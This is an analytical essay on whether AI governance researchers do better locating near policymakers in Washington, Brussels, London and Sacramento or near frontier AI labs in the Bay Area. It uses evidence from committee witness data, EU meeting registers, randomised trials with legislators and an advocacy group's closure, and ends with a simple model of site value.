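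In the first weeks, though, committees mostly turned to well-known experts who were used to giving evidence, could speak about the virus at a few days' notice and were comfortable on camera. Being known therefore remained an advantage even when witnesses didn't have to travel. The subject had also changed, and any committee studying a pandemic would want to hear from Taiwan, however hard the trip. The officials give no figures on where witnesses lived before and after travel became unnecessary.

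House of Commons committees have continued to take evidence remotely. A House official later told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that in many cases more than half of select committee witnesses were now appearing remotely. The official said committees found it easier to assemble panels at short notice from other parts of the country or abroad, and thought this had probably widened the range of people they heard. This is an insider's impression, but it concerns the same difficulty that Geddes thought favoured Londoners. According to the Modernisation Committee's *Virtual participation by Members in select committee meetings* (2026), witnesses still routinely join by video, while MPs have to attend in person.

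The US House of Representatives also tried remote testimony and then stopped. Roll Call's *As Republicans end remote testimony, Democrats worry about diversity* (2023) reported that about 60% of witnesses at full committee hearings in 2021 and 2022 appeared remotely. Officials from Guam saved about 48 hours of travel and nearly $2,000 in airfare for a one-hour hearing. A doctor testified on veterans' health care and then performed surgery in Seattle. Nydia Velázquez, a Democrat who chaired the Small Business Committee, said she could get better-qualified witnesses when they did not have to travel. Bloomberg Law's *Virtual Hearings on Capitol Hill Likely to Outlast the Pandemic* (2021) had expected the practice to stay.

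After Republicans won the House, they almost ended remote testimony in January 2023, arguing that committees work more efficiently in person. One chairman also recalled a witness who had left a virtual hearing early after Republicans asked about his old tweets. The House Rules Committee's *Regulations for the Remote Participation of Committee Witnesses* keep the restriction for the current Congress and require government witnesses to appear in person. Other witnesses may appear by video only in cases of extreme hardship or other exceptional circumstances, and the committee's chair needs written approval from the majority leader.

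Since 2023, one chamber has welcomed distant witnesses while the other has made nearly all of them travel. A researcher could learn a good deal by repeating Geddes's count in both London and Washington for years before and after the pandemic. Roll Call's figure cannot replace that count because it records how witnesses appeared, not where they lived. For example, a think tank analyst who testified in 2021 from an apartment a mile from the Capitol would have counted as remote.

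The House rule costs most AI governance groups little. Committees rarely pay witnesses' expenses, so an expert from Berkeley or their employer usually has to pay for a flight and a hotel, sometimes at a week's notice. That is an obstacle for a veteran without a car or a parent without childcare. An organisation the size of METR can easily afford it, and even an expert who testified five times a year would not need to live in Washington. If moving there helps, it must be mainly through the conversations before and after hearings, and no legislature keeps a good record of those.

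### Offices in Brussels without meetings

Since late 2014, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has published lists of the meetings that outside organisations hold with commissioners, their cabinets (the commissioners' personal advisers) and the directors-general who run its departments. One study matched these records to a 2015 survey of interest groups. The researchers approached 2,038 groups that worked at the EU level and had a presence in Brussels, and 738 replied. Of these, 559 had members and gave enough information for the analysis.

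Between December 2014 and October 2017, only 196 of the 559 groups with a presence in the city (35%) had any meetings listed in the published diaries of its most senior officials. Those 196 groups had between one and 116 meetings each, with an average of about eight.

Some of the other 363 may never have asked for a meeting. Others probably met the more junior officials who write first drafts, and those meetings were not in the data. A technical expert might prefer such a meeting to half an hour with a commissioner. The study also has no comparison group outside Brussels, so it cannot show how many meetings the same organisations would have had if they were based in Warsaw or Madrid. Being in Brussels is not enough to get access at the top, but it could still help a great deal.

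A group's internal organisation did predict how many meetings it had. The researchers gave each group up to three points: one if its staff could make decisions such as hiring without asking the members, one if its leaders had real control over its positions, and one if it had specialised committees to produce expertise. With other characteristics held constant, their model predicted about two meetings for a group with none of these features and about 21 for a group with all three, though the higher figure is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly nine. The score also predicted whether a group had any meetings.

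Groups that gave their members more say had no more meetings than others, although the Commission has long said it wants to hear from representative organisations. Officials seem to have preferred groups that could give a quick, informed answer. Causation may also run partly the other way, with groups that have many meetings hiring specialists to prepare for them. Most AI governance institutes have no members, so the study would have left them out, but they tend to be small, centralised and expert, roughly like the groups that did well.

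More recent figures suggest that politics can change access even when no organisation relocates. The Good Lobby (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for fairer lobbying, drew on the news service Table.Media's analysis of meetings with commissioners' cabinets. In 2025, individual companies had 40% of the meetings and trade associations had 29%. Nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) had 16%, down from 22% during Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president. In the cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplifying EU rules, businesses and professional associations had 84% of the meetings and NGOs had 7%.

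Few NGOs probably left Brussels between the two terms. The Commission's priorities shifted from the Green Deal, its environmental programme, to economic competitiveness, and companies had more to offer on the new subject. Among individual companies, American ones had the most meetings, ahead of German and French ones, even though their headquarters were farthest away. They presumably sent staff who live in Brussels, so an office there may still be useful. These patterns suggest that a local office works best for an organisation whose subject officials already want to discuss.

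The earlier study found no difference between business and other groups after controlling for resources and organisation. This is consistent with the 2026 shares, which count all meetings without controlling for either. A large company can afford more staff in Brussels than a small NGO, and each staff member can ask for meetings.

### Two experiments with American legislators

Surveys and witness lists cannot separate the effect of contact from the qualities of the people who seek it. Two randomised trials come closer to doing so, because the politicians who had contact with researchers were chosen at random.

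Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested a service called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration on the US Congress in 2019. They divided 96 congressional offices at random into two groups, and did the same with 226 researchers who worked on children and families. For offices that received the service, it worked in several steps:

1. A trained policy associate met the staff and asked what they were working on and what evidence they needed.
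2. The associate found researchers in the network who knew the subject.
3. The researchers, who had been through training on how Congress works, met the staff in a session that the associate ran.
4. The office could then ask for more, such as a fact sheet, a briefing, testimony or comments on a draft bill.

The other offices received research materials that were already public. The other researchers received an ordinary training course on working with policymakers.

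Over the next six months, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research evidence. The share of offices that introduced at least one bill with such language was 23.3% higher in the group with the service. The two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial. The service did not make offices more likely to introduce a bill on children and families, but it seems to have changed how they wrote their bills.

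Staff in the matched offices also rated research 7% higher as a way of understanding issues, but no higher as a direct basis for policy decisions or as a way of defending positions they already held. Researchers in the control group did less policy work as the trial went on, while the matched researchers kept theirs up.

This is among the best evidence that contact with researchers changes what legislators do, but the change is narrow. A bill could gain a point for calling for a study or mentioning peer-reviewed work, even if the evidence didn't support its main provisions. Most bills in Congress never become law. The team that ran the service also evaluated it. Child welfare has decades of research and little organised opposition from industry, so an AI bill that would cost a frontier lab money is a harder case.

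In an earlier pilot with ten congressional offices, matched researchers received 79 requests, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. The pilot lasted 230 days, according to *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, so each office made about one request a month on average. The most common requests were for reviews of ways to prevent a problem (37%) and summaries of its causes (23%), both of which staff could have received by email.

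The second trial tested email directly. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees across the United States to receive fact sheets during the first year of the pandemic. Another 1,016 received nothing. The emails, up to 75 of them, went out in the name of the researcher who had written the fact sheet. Each briefly explained why the subject mattered at that moment and offered to answer questions.

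Legislators who received the emails published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that used research language. Posts with technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods, rose by 67%, though posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 31%. These posts don't show that the emails affected laws, and legislators were unusually interested in health research in 2020. But the researchers reached thousands of politicians without visiting any of them. Each round of fact sheets led, on average, to two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify.

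### Location or a broker

Neither trial varied how far the researchers lived from the legislators. In the congressional trial, every office was in Washington, whether or not it received the service. The matched offices also had an associate who asked what they needed and found someone who could supply it. The associate's first meeting with an office was often in person, but an office could meet remotely and still count as matched. The benefit therefore seems to come at least partly from the associate, and it is unclear how much the associate's own location matters.

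The email trial also depended on a broker, although it looks like a success for working at a distance. Scott and colleagues chose subjects that legislative staff had already raised in conversations with the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. When several offices asked about the same subject, the team took this as a sign that it was timely and sent a fact sheet on it to many more offices.

Scott and colleagues summarise earlier research that supports this. Policymakers are most likely to use evidence that arrives when they need it, bears on their current work, is short and suitably worded, and comes with a chance to talk to the researcher. A good broker can arrange all of this for an author who lives elsewhere. However, brokers are expensive because relationships take a lot of staff time. Crowley and colleagues warn that their approach may be out of reach for organisations that don't already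 have such relationships.

Politicians also care what kind of institution a researcher belongs to. Scott and colleagues cite studies finding that American lawmakers tend to trust university research more than work from think tanks or advocacy groups. In one survey, more than half of state legislators valued research highly, but less than a quarter said they had access to good research. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, which concerns health policy, the legislators interviewed all favoured expanding independent research agencies. They also supported fellowships and joint seminars with universities, and one wished academics would contact them more. For some audiences, a researcher may gain more from a university post than from an office near the legislature. GovAI gave up its formal tie to Oxford in 2021.

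This evidence fits Apollo Research's plan to put someone in Washington to deal with officials while its researchers stay with their technical colleagues. It gives less support to GovAI's hope of employing dozens of researchers there. Employing them might still be worthwhile, because AI governance has fewer settled findings than child welfare. A broker can pass on a summary of what is known about preventing child abuse, but if an official asks how to define a dangerous AI system, there may be no findings to summarize. A researcher may have to work out an answer with the official over several conversations, and would probably understand the problem better as a result.

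An inexpensive experiment could settle some of this. A group that briefs many congressional offices could choose at random which get a visit and which get a video call, then count how many in each group follow up with a question. To test the broker's value, it could send the same analysis to another set of offices without an introduction.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was an advocacy group in Washington that wanted Congress to pass strong laws against catastrophic risks from AI. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced models, with independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. It closed in 2025, after about two years. A former employee then published an account of what it had done and why it closed.

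The group lived near policymakers and had frequent access to them, though proximity alone may not explain that access. Its staff met with congressional staffers 406 times, mostly in the second year. They also held eight briefings for more than 150 staffers in total, hosted happy hours, and ran an event where research teams demonstrated AI risks. Several offices invited them to suggest safety measures for defence and spending bills, and they submitted fifteen.

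The evidence of influence is weaker. In three cases, offices accepted the group's edits to draft bills. One edit gave a safety office more powers, and another protected the financial independence of safety officials. Three offices quoted the group when they announced bills it had endorsed. A congressman the group had supported later wrote to AI companies about their security commitments in words similar to those in its questionnaire. The former employee thought nobody really knew how much difference the work had made.

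That is a candid assessment from someone with a reason to give a more favorable one. The group had three edits accepted in 406 meetings, but most of the meetings had other purposes, such as introducing the subject to people who had never thought about it. The group's director estimated that a typical staffer with several subjects to cover could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. Many of the relationships were also less than a year old when the group closed, and it had expected them to produce results later.

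The immediate cause of the closure was that donors who had given large sums in 2024 turned the group down in 2025. The former employee blames both the group's own mistakes and the habits of funders. The group hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. The former employee argues that funders set a very high bar for advocacy because it can backfire, for instance by turning AI safety into a partisan issue, and that they prefer research because they know it better and can see its results sooner.

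Other AI advocacy groups in Washington did find money, and reviewers of the account told its author that the group's own failings had probably mattered more than any general reluctance to fund advocacy. Either way, distance was not the problem, because the group's office was a short walk from Congress. Being that close could not make up for the weaknesses in expertise and management that the account describes, which resemble what the Brussels study measured as organisational capacity.

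AI groups elsewhere, including CivAI in Berkeley and Apollo Research in London, have also reached officials. CivAI's total of more than 200 briefings is not comparable with the 406 meetings, because it includes briefings to civil society organisations and the two groups may have counted differently. Both also had reasons to publish a large number.

Better data on access to AI policymakers would be easiest to collect in Brussels, where the Commission publishes a register of the organisations its senior officials meet. A researcher could pick out the meetings about AI, check whether each organisation had a Brussels office at the time, and see whether organisations had more meetings after opening one. Congress publishes no comparable register of its staff's meetings, so a similar study in Washington would depend on groups agreeing to share their calendars.

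## Washington, Brussels and London compared

Of the three cities, only London has both policymakers and a frontier lab's headquarters. Ministers, AISI and the headquarters of Google DeepMind are within a few miles of one another there. Most of the labs are an ocean away from Brussels. Washington has no frontier lab's headquarters either, though the labs have been enlarging their policy teams there. Researchers in California can also be near both, since the state's legislators, who passed the first American law aimed at frontier models, work within driving distance of OpenAI and Anthropic.

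| City | Who decides on AI | Powers over labs in late 2026 | Labs in or near the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Congress, the White House, federal agencies | Mostly voluntary agreements on testing and auditing | Policy offices |
| Brussels | European Commission and its AI Office; Parliament and member states for new laws | Can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers | Policy offices |
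| London | Ministers and Parliament, with AISI as technical adviser | Testing by agreement with the companies | Google DeepMind's headquarters, offices of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Sacramento | Governor, legislature and state agencies | Compulsory disclosure, with civil penalties | Several headquarters within about two hours' drive |

### Washington

Most of the leading labs are American companies, so the US government probably has more power over them than any other government does, but during 2026 it mainly obtained promises from them.

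In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day window for reviewing frontier models before release. National security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks but could not approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By August officials had finished the framework for these previews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reported that many details stayed confidential. In September the White House still had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

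On 29 September the President gathered technology leaders at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with four layers of controls and auditing, including independent board oversight. A new presidential body, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and they set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

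Even in Washington, an analyst would have needed a trusted contact in the government or at one of the companies to read the August framework. Most of the companies' staff are in California.

Congress is more open to outsiders because its members publish their drafts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under discussion in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, which suggests that the "voluntary" reviews may work rather like approvals. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three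 sponsors, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may help the bills, though the President would still have to sign them. Researchers can read the three drafts, which differ in many ways worth analysing.

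Among federal bodies, a technical researcher would most naturally approach CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the US Department of Commerce, the President ordered the executive branch on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Some people still use the center's old name.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from early November, described an institution in some trouble, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director had lasted days and the next a few months, and nobody had permanently replaced them. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared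 that this would politicise the centre's findings, while others hoped it would bring more prominence and perhaps more money. The optimists were applying the usual argument for being near decision-makers to a body that was itself part of government.

In December 2025 the centre was seeking outside experts through federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. But NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated at the end of September 2026, listed six teams, none of them hiring. The centre's jobs also require US citizenship. The most accessible remaining route is commenting on drafts, which a specialist in Nairobi can do as easily as one in Washington, though the centre may give more weight to people it knows. In late November it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring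 how much AI improves people's performance, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

AI labs see value in having an office in Washington. In 2025 Jack Clark, then Anthropic's head of policy, told Axios that the company felt more strongly than ever that it was important to be close to policymakers (*Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*). Anthropic had outgrown a coworking space and planned to double its Washington staff and open an official office in 2026. Early in 2026, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* reported that the company was tripling its policy team and would open a permanent office that spring, with registered lobbyists from both parties.

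Axios gives no headcounts, so even the tripled team may be small. The two figures also cover different groups, because the Washington staff in the 2025 plan worked on products and on trust and safety as well as policy. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it too would open a Washington office in 2026. By August 2026 it was also asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Clark already had everything people hope to gain by moving to San Francisco, and Anthropic still paid for an office near Congress. This is some evidence that being near policymakers is valuable, though a company with so much at stake in legislation has more reason to keep people there than a research group does. Governance researchers in Washington can now meet lab employees without flying to California because of the expansion, but a lobbyist is unlikely to know technical details such as which permission an engineer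 relaxed last week.

### Brussels

The European Commission has stronger legal powers over frontier labs than any official in Washington or London. It can evaluate their models, fine them and, since August 2026, restrict their access to the European market. Its AI Office does most of the technical work. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to any changes to the AI Act, and their negotiators also meet in Brussels.

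Most of the AI companies the EU regulates are in California. They keep policy staff in Brussels, but none of the leading labs has its headquarters or main research team there. OpenAI's European headquarters are in Dublin, and it has promised to make London its largest research hub outside San Francisco, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office*. A researcher who moves to Brussels gets close to the officials with the most power, but gives up casual contact with the people who build the models.

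Being near policymakers may matter less than it seems, because researchers who lived elsewhere helped write the most detailed European rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The AI Act sets general duties for developers and leaves much of the detail on these models to a code of practice. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act.

The AI Office organised the drafting between the summer of 2024 and July 2025. It invited applications from model developers, businesses that use their models, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders, and nearly 1,000 participants joined. They met online, starting with a general session on 30 September 2024, then divided into four working groups that dealt with transparency and copyright, with identifying the most serious risks, with technical ways to reduce them, and with how companies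 should manage risk internally. The independent experts who led the groups published three drafts, taking written comments and holding discussions on each, and then produced the final version.

Few, if any, of these experts worked in Brussels. Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical measures, is based in Montreal. Marietje Schaake, of Stanford University, led the group on internal risk management. Her deputies were Anka Reuel, also of Stanford, who led the research on open problems in technical governance, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. For most of the time he was helping to write the European code, GovAI had no office in Brussels and had not yet opened its London office.

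This is probably the best example so far of outside researchers shaping a frontier AI rule from a distance. The process was unusually open, but the AI Office chose the experts, most of whom already had strong reputations. Model developers had separate workshops with the experts, and civil society groups complained that this gave industry an advantage. The Commission and the member states then decided, without the other participants, whether the finished code was adequate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

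Enforcement is likely to be less open than drafting, because officials will not ask 1,000 people to comment before deciding whether to investigate a company. The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who can warn the AI Office about risks from particular models, and panel members can do much of that work from their own universities. Other researchers will need to know somebody in the AI Office. An address in Brussels might help, though most of the interest groups in the study of Commission diaries had one and still had no listed meetings with senior officials.

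### London

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models because the companies let it. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the leading labs, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) noted that the government had not introduced new legislation on AI. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

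AISI makes up for some of this with money and with staff who are close enough for ministers to ask what a new model can do. When its first chair arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, the department responsible for technology employed one AI researcher. Less than a year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and an advisory board that included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. If the ABC News comparison is right, its budget is now about $80 million a year.

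Researchers can reach AISI by joining it or by contributing to its technical work. In 2024 it released Inspect, the software platform it uses for evaluations, for anyone to use. It also provided the staff for an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired with input from representatives of 30 countries. Researchers did not need to be based in London to contribute to either. But to influence a minister's decision about legislation, they would still need to go through civil servants, advisers and members of Parliament, most of whom work in Westminster.

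London also has more of the labs' own researchers than Washington or Brussels. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in King's Cross, less than three miles from Parliament. OpenAI has about 200 staff in the city. Only around 30 are researchers, according to Tech.eu, and the others include engineers, salespeople and policy staff. OpenAI expects to open an office in King's Cross in 2027 with room for 544 people. Anthropic also has a London office.

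GovAI's move from Oxford to London brought it closer to both civil servants and staff at Google DeepMind, so it fits the arguments for being near policymakers and for being near labs. If its work becomes better informed and more widely used, that won't settle which matters more, because each side will credit the contacts it favours.

A move to Washington or Brussels is more informative than one to London, because the organisation gives up easy contact with most lab researchers to gain contact with officials. A London group could still learn something by recording where the idea for each project came from, who supplied the facts and who used the result. If officials asked most of the questions and lab employees answered few of them, that would favour being near policymakers, even within a single city.

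Being near policymakers and labs in London is also less useful than it may appear. No law in force at the end of 2025 allowed British officials to fine a lab for failing a safety test. OpenAI's leaders decide on releases in San Francisco, so a researcher who knows its London staff well may still hear about a decision late. Google DeepMind is the exception because its leadership is in London, but its parent company is in California. The labs also have some leverage over the government. OpenAI paused a large British data centre project, citing energy costs and regulation, days before it announced its new office.

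### Government offices in San Francisco

Two governments have put some of their technical staff near the labs. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced its first overseas office, in San Francisco. AISI hoped to recruit staff and make research contacts there, and to collaborate closely with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI.

Neither statement lists access to the labs among the reasons. However, Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* reported that the office would let Britain engage with the largest labs headquartered in London and San Francisco. The government planned to start with a technical team under a research director. AISI was still hiring researchers for its London teams and had not yet advertised any posts in San Francisco, so it was adding an outpost rather than moving.

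Researchers can work with an American agency from California, because CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco as well as one in Washington. NIST, which houses CAISI and has its headquarters in Maryland, near Washington, does not explain the San Francisco office. It is probably there to be near AI labs, since CAISI is supposed to be industry's main point of contact with the federal government and evaluates labs' most capable models before release. CAISI's staff generally work in person, so the office also opens most of its jobs to engineers who don't want to leave the Bay Area.

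The US Commerce and State Departments also used San Francisco for the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, according to NIST. For a couple of days in November 2024, a researcher there was closer to many of the world's AI testing officials than one in Washington or London.

Because of these offices, somebody who designs model evaluations might find colleagues from AISI, CAISI and several labs in San Francisco without living in a capital, but somebody who wants to change a clause in a bill would find few of the people who write it there. The difference could shrink if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, because the Act would bring more federal staff to the Bay Area to work as evaluators inside the companies, and some of them would presumably advise the regulator on its standards. For now, the people in San Francisco who test models for the government are nearly 2,500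 miles from the people in Washington who decide what to do about the results.

### Sacramento

Sacramento, California's capital, is about 90 miles from San Francisco. A researcher in Berkeley can drive to a morning hearing there and be back at work in the afternoon. Researchers in the Bay Area therefore have less need to choose between policymakers and labs than those in Washington or Brussels. Sacramento's policymakers have also already used their power.

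California's SB 53 requires disclosures from the largest developers and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't let state officials approve or stop a release. The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu, so even a hundred violations would cost it very little. The law probably works more through embarrassment and what officials and researchers learn from the disclosures than through fines.

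Researchers strongly influenced the bill's design. Its template was a report by the governor's panel, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank based in Washington. Li and Chayes worked within driving distance of both the governor and the labs, but they were prominent enough that the governor might well have chosen them even if they had lived in Boston.

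Less famous researchers may have a better chance with the work that follows a law's passage. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes, for instance to which models and developers the law covers. Each review is an opening for someone who understands both how labs train models and how state agencies work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Ziosi and twelve others, including Cuéllar, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

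Sacramento's importance also depends on Washington. The House draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A researcher who had just moved to California to work on state rules could have had much less to work on. By December, none of the three leading frontier AI bills would have overridden stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Anthropic supported SB 53, but Clark told Axios that the lab would have preferred a federal rule and was willing to try what was available because time might be short.

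### One Bay Area, many capitals

Officials can act only within their jurisdictions, so a researcher who wants to affect the rules in the United States, the EU and Britain has three sets of officials to get to know. Moving closer to one set means moving away from the others, so people who want to be near policymakers tend to spread out. The labs are much more concentrated. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the Bay Area, and people who want to be near labs tend to gather there because a single office is near most of the leading American developers.

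Even the EU makes its decisions in more than one place, and Paris is one of them. In late 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments resisted binding rules for general-purpose models. The AI company Mistral is also based in Paris. A researcher who knew everyone in the Commission could still have missed the most important argument that autumn, especially if they didn't speak French. Officials in Brussels do much of their work in English, but national officials often discuss a position in their own language first.

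Many governments are represented in Geneva, but none of them governs the labs from there. The city hosts several United Nations agencies, and the UN chose it for the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026. A researcher could meet diplomats there from dozens of countries that would be expensive to visit one by one. But diplomats cannot order a company to delay a model, and most need instructions from home before they agree to anything.

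Beijing, like London, has both a national government and important AI developers, including Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Chinese regulators have more direct power than British ones, since companies generally have to register generative AI services with them before offering the services to the public. Foreign researchers would need fluent Chinese and would face political limits on what they could say and whom they could meet. They can study some of the models from abroad, because developers have released the weights for download. NIST says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has assessed one such model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

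Governments also want different things, so a good reputation in one capital may not help in another. One of CAISI's official duties is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An analyst who had spent years helping the Commission enforce the AI Act might be less welcome there than a stranger. Labs differ too, but adapting an evaluation method from one company's models to another's usually takes less work than turning a bill into a European regulation.

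A small organisation is hard to spread across several capitals. Twelve researchers in San Francisco can meet every day, but if they were divided equally among Washington, Brussels, London and Sacramento, each office would have only three people. An office that lost one of them would lose a third of its staff and perhaps most of its contacts. Choosing a single capital avoids that problem, but the organisation then has to guess which government will matter most.

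Some researchers have worked on several jurisdictions without living in all of them. Ziosi was at Oxford when she helped lead the European code's working group on identifying serious risks, and two years later she co-wrote a piece on California's law for a Washington think tank.

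## Whether this weakens the case for locating near labs

GovAI's decision to expand in Washington seems to weaken the case for locating AI safety work near the frontier labs. How much it does so depends on the claim. The claim could be that all safety work belongs near labs, that technical work which depends on labs belongs there, or that a safety organisation should go there unless it has a reason to go elsewhere. People tend to switch between these claims without noticing.

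### Three claims about where safety work belongs

If governance research counts as safety work, then not all safety work should be near labs. Somebody trying to correct a definition in a House bill the night before a vote needs to know the member's staff, and living near OpenAI would hardly help. A defender of the claim could call governance a separate field, but the claim would then not apply to the nearly half of people in AI safety who do non-technical work.

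The claim about technical work that depends on labs is unaffected. Bill drafters may do better in Washington, but that isn't evidence of whether METR's six staff do better inside Anthropic's offices. There are reasons to doubt the claim, such as how much METR learned from documents and written answers, but they have nothing to do with governance research.

For this claim, whether research depends on labs matters more than whether it is technical. Some technical work, such as developing a mathematical theory of how AI systems reason, may never require a lab's models, while a political scientist studying a lab's internal controls may need contact with the lab every week.

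The claim that labs are the right default is harder to assess, and it is probably the one that guides real choices most often. Manifold Markets' *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025) is a funding application that the founders of Mox, a coworking space, shared with Open Philanthropy. They praised the existing venues in Berkeley but chose San Francisco because Anthropic, OpenAI and the venture capital firms are there. They also mentioned that many of the people they hoped to attract already lived in the city. That reasoning is sensible for a building meant to serve researchers, start-ups and people in effective altruism. A governance group that followed it would end up near the labs without asking whether it needed to be there.

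A default saves effort when it suits most of the people who follow it. When technical researchers dominated AI safety, a newcomer who moved near the labs had a good chance of being right. Technical researchers no longer dominate the field, and some of them don't depend on labs. Even counting the governance researchers who do, moving near the labs may now be the right choice only about half the time.

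That shifts the burden of proof, so a founder who proposes San Francisco for a general safety organisation should be able to name the lab staff, models or decisions that the work requires, just as a founder who proposes Washington should be able to name the officials. Locating near the labs is still a reasonable default for a group that only tests frontier models. Hiring is also some reason to locate there, and it was the first reason AISI gave for its San Francisco office. But a policy group recruits lawyers, economists and former officials, who are at least as easy to find in a capital.

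### The premise both sides share

People who favour locating near labs and people who favour locating near capitals agree that researchers should work near those whose decisions or information they depend on, but disagree about who those people are. GovAI's presence in Washington therefore supports proximity in general, and counts only against the idea that researchers should always locate near labs.

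Much of the evidence on location strengthens or weakens the cases for being near policymakers and near labs together. Researchers in Oxford, Stanford and Montreal helped write Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI mostly online. If that worked well, it is a reason to doubt that researchers need to live in Brussels, and some reason to doubt that they need to live in San Francisco. Likewise, a trial showing that congressional offices respond better to visits than to video calls would also give some support to locating near labs.

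Someone could believe without contradiction that being nearby matters more in one kind of city than in the other. Congressional staff meet outsiders as part of their job, whereas lab employees often can't discuss their work, so a year of dinners in Washington might produce more usable information than a year in San Francisco. An evaluator with permission to see a lab's internal records could easily learn more in San Francisco.

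Only the people who want researchers to work away from both question the premise, because they think contact has costs as well as benefits.

### A simple model

The shared premise can be written as a sum. For each kind of contact, such as officials or lab staff, multiply the number of contacts by what each is worth to the work and by the share of that contact the group would keep from a given city. Then add the results:

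Value of a site = sum of (number of contacts × worth of each × share kept from that site)

The share kept is 1 when the group and its contacts are in the same city. Suppose two organisations are each choosing between a capital and a lab city. All the numbers are invented.

Group A writes policy proposals. It could have 60 contacts among officials, worth 1 unit each, and would lose 50% of that contact if it were based far from them. It could also have 10 contacts at labs, worth 2 units each because they supply facts it can't get elsewhere. It would lose only 20% of that contact at a distance, since a phone call is often enough. Group B studies how labs control their models. It could have 10 contacts among officials and 60 at labs, worth 1 unit each, and at a distance it would lose 50% of its contact with officials and 40% of its contact with labs.

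| | A in the capital | A in the lab city | B in the capital | B in the lab city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 60 × 1 × 1 = 60 | 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30 | 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Lab staff | 10 × 2 × 0.8 = 16 | 10 × 2 × 1 = 20 | 60 × 1 × 0.6 = 36 | 60 × 1 × 1 = 60 |
| Total | 76 | 50 | 46 | 65 |

Group A should choose the capital and Group B the lab city, although both are applying the same rule.

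Only a large change would reverse A's choice. The lab city would be better only if A lost less than about 7% of its official contact by living there, or if each lab contact were worth more than 15 units instead of 2. A would do better in the capital, by 60 to 50, even if it lost all its lab contacts by moving there.

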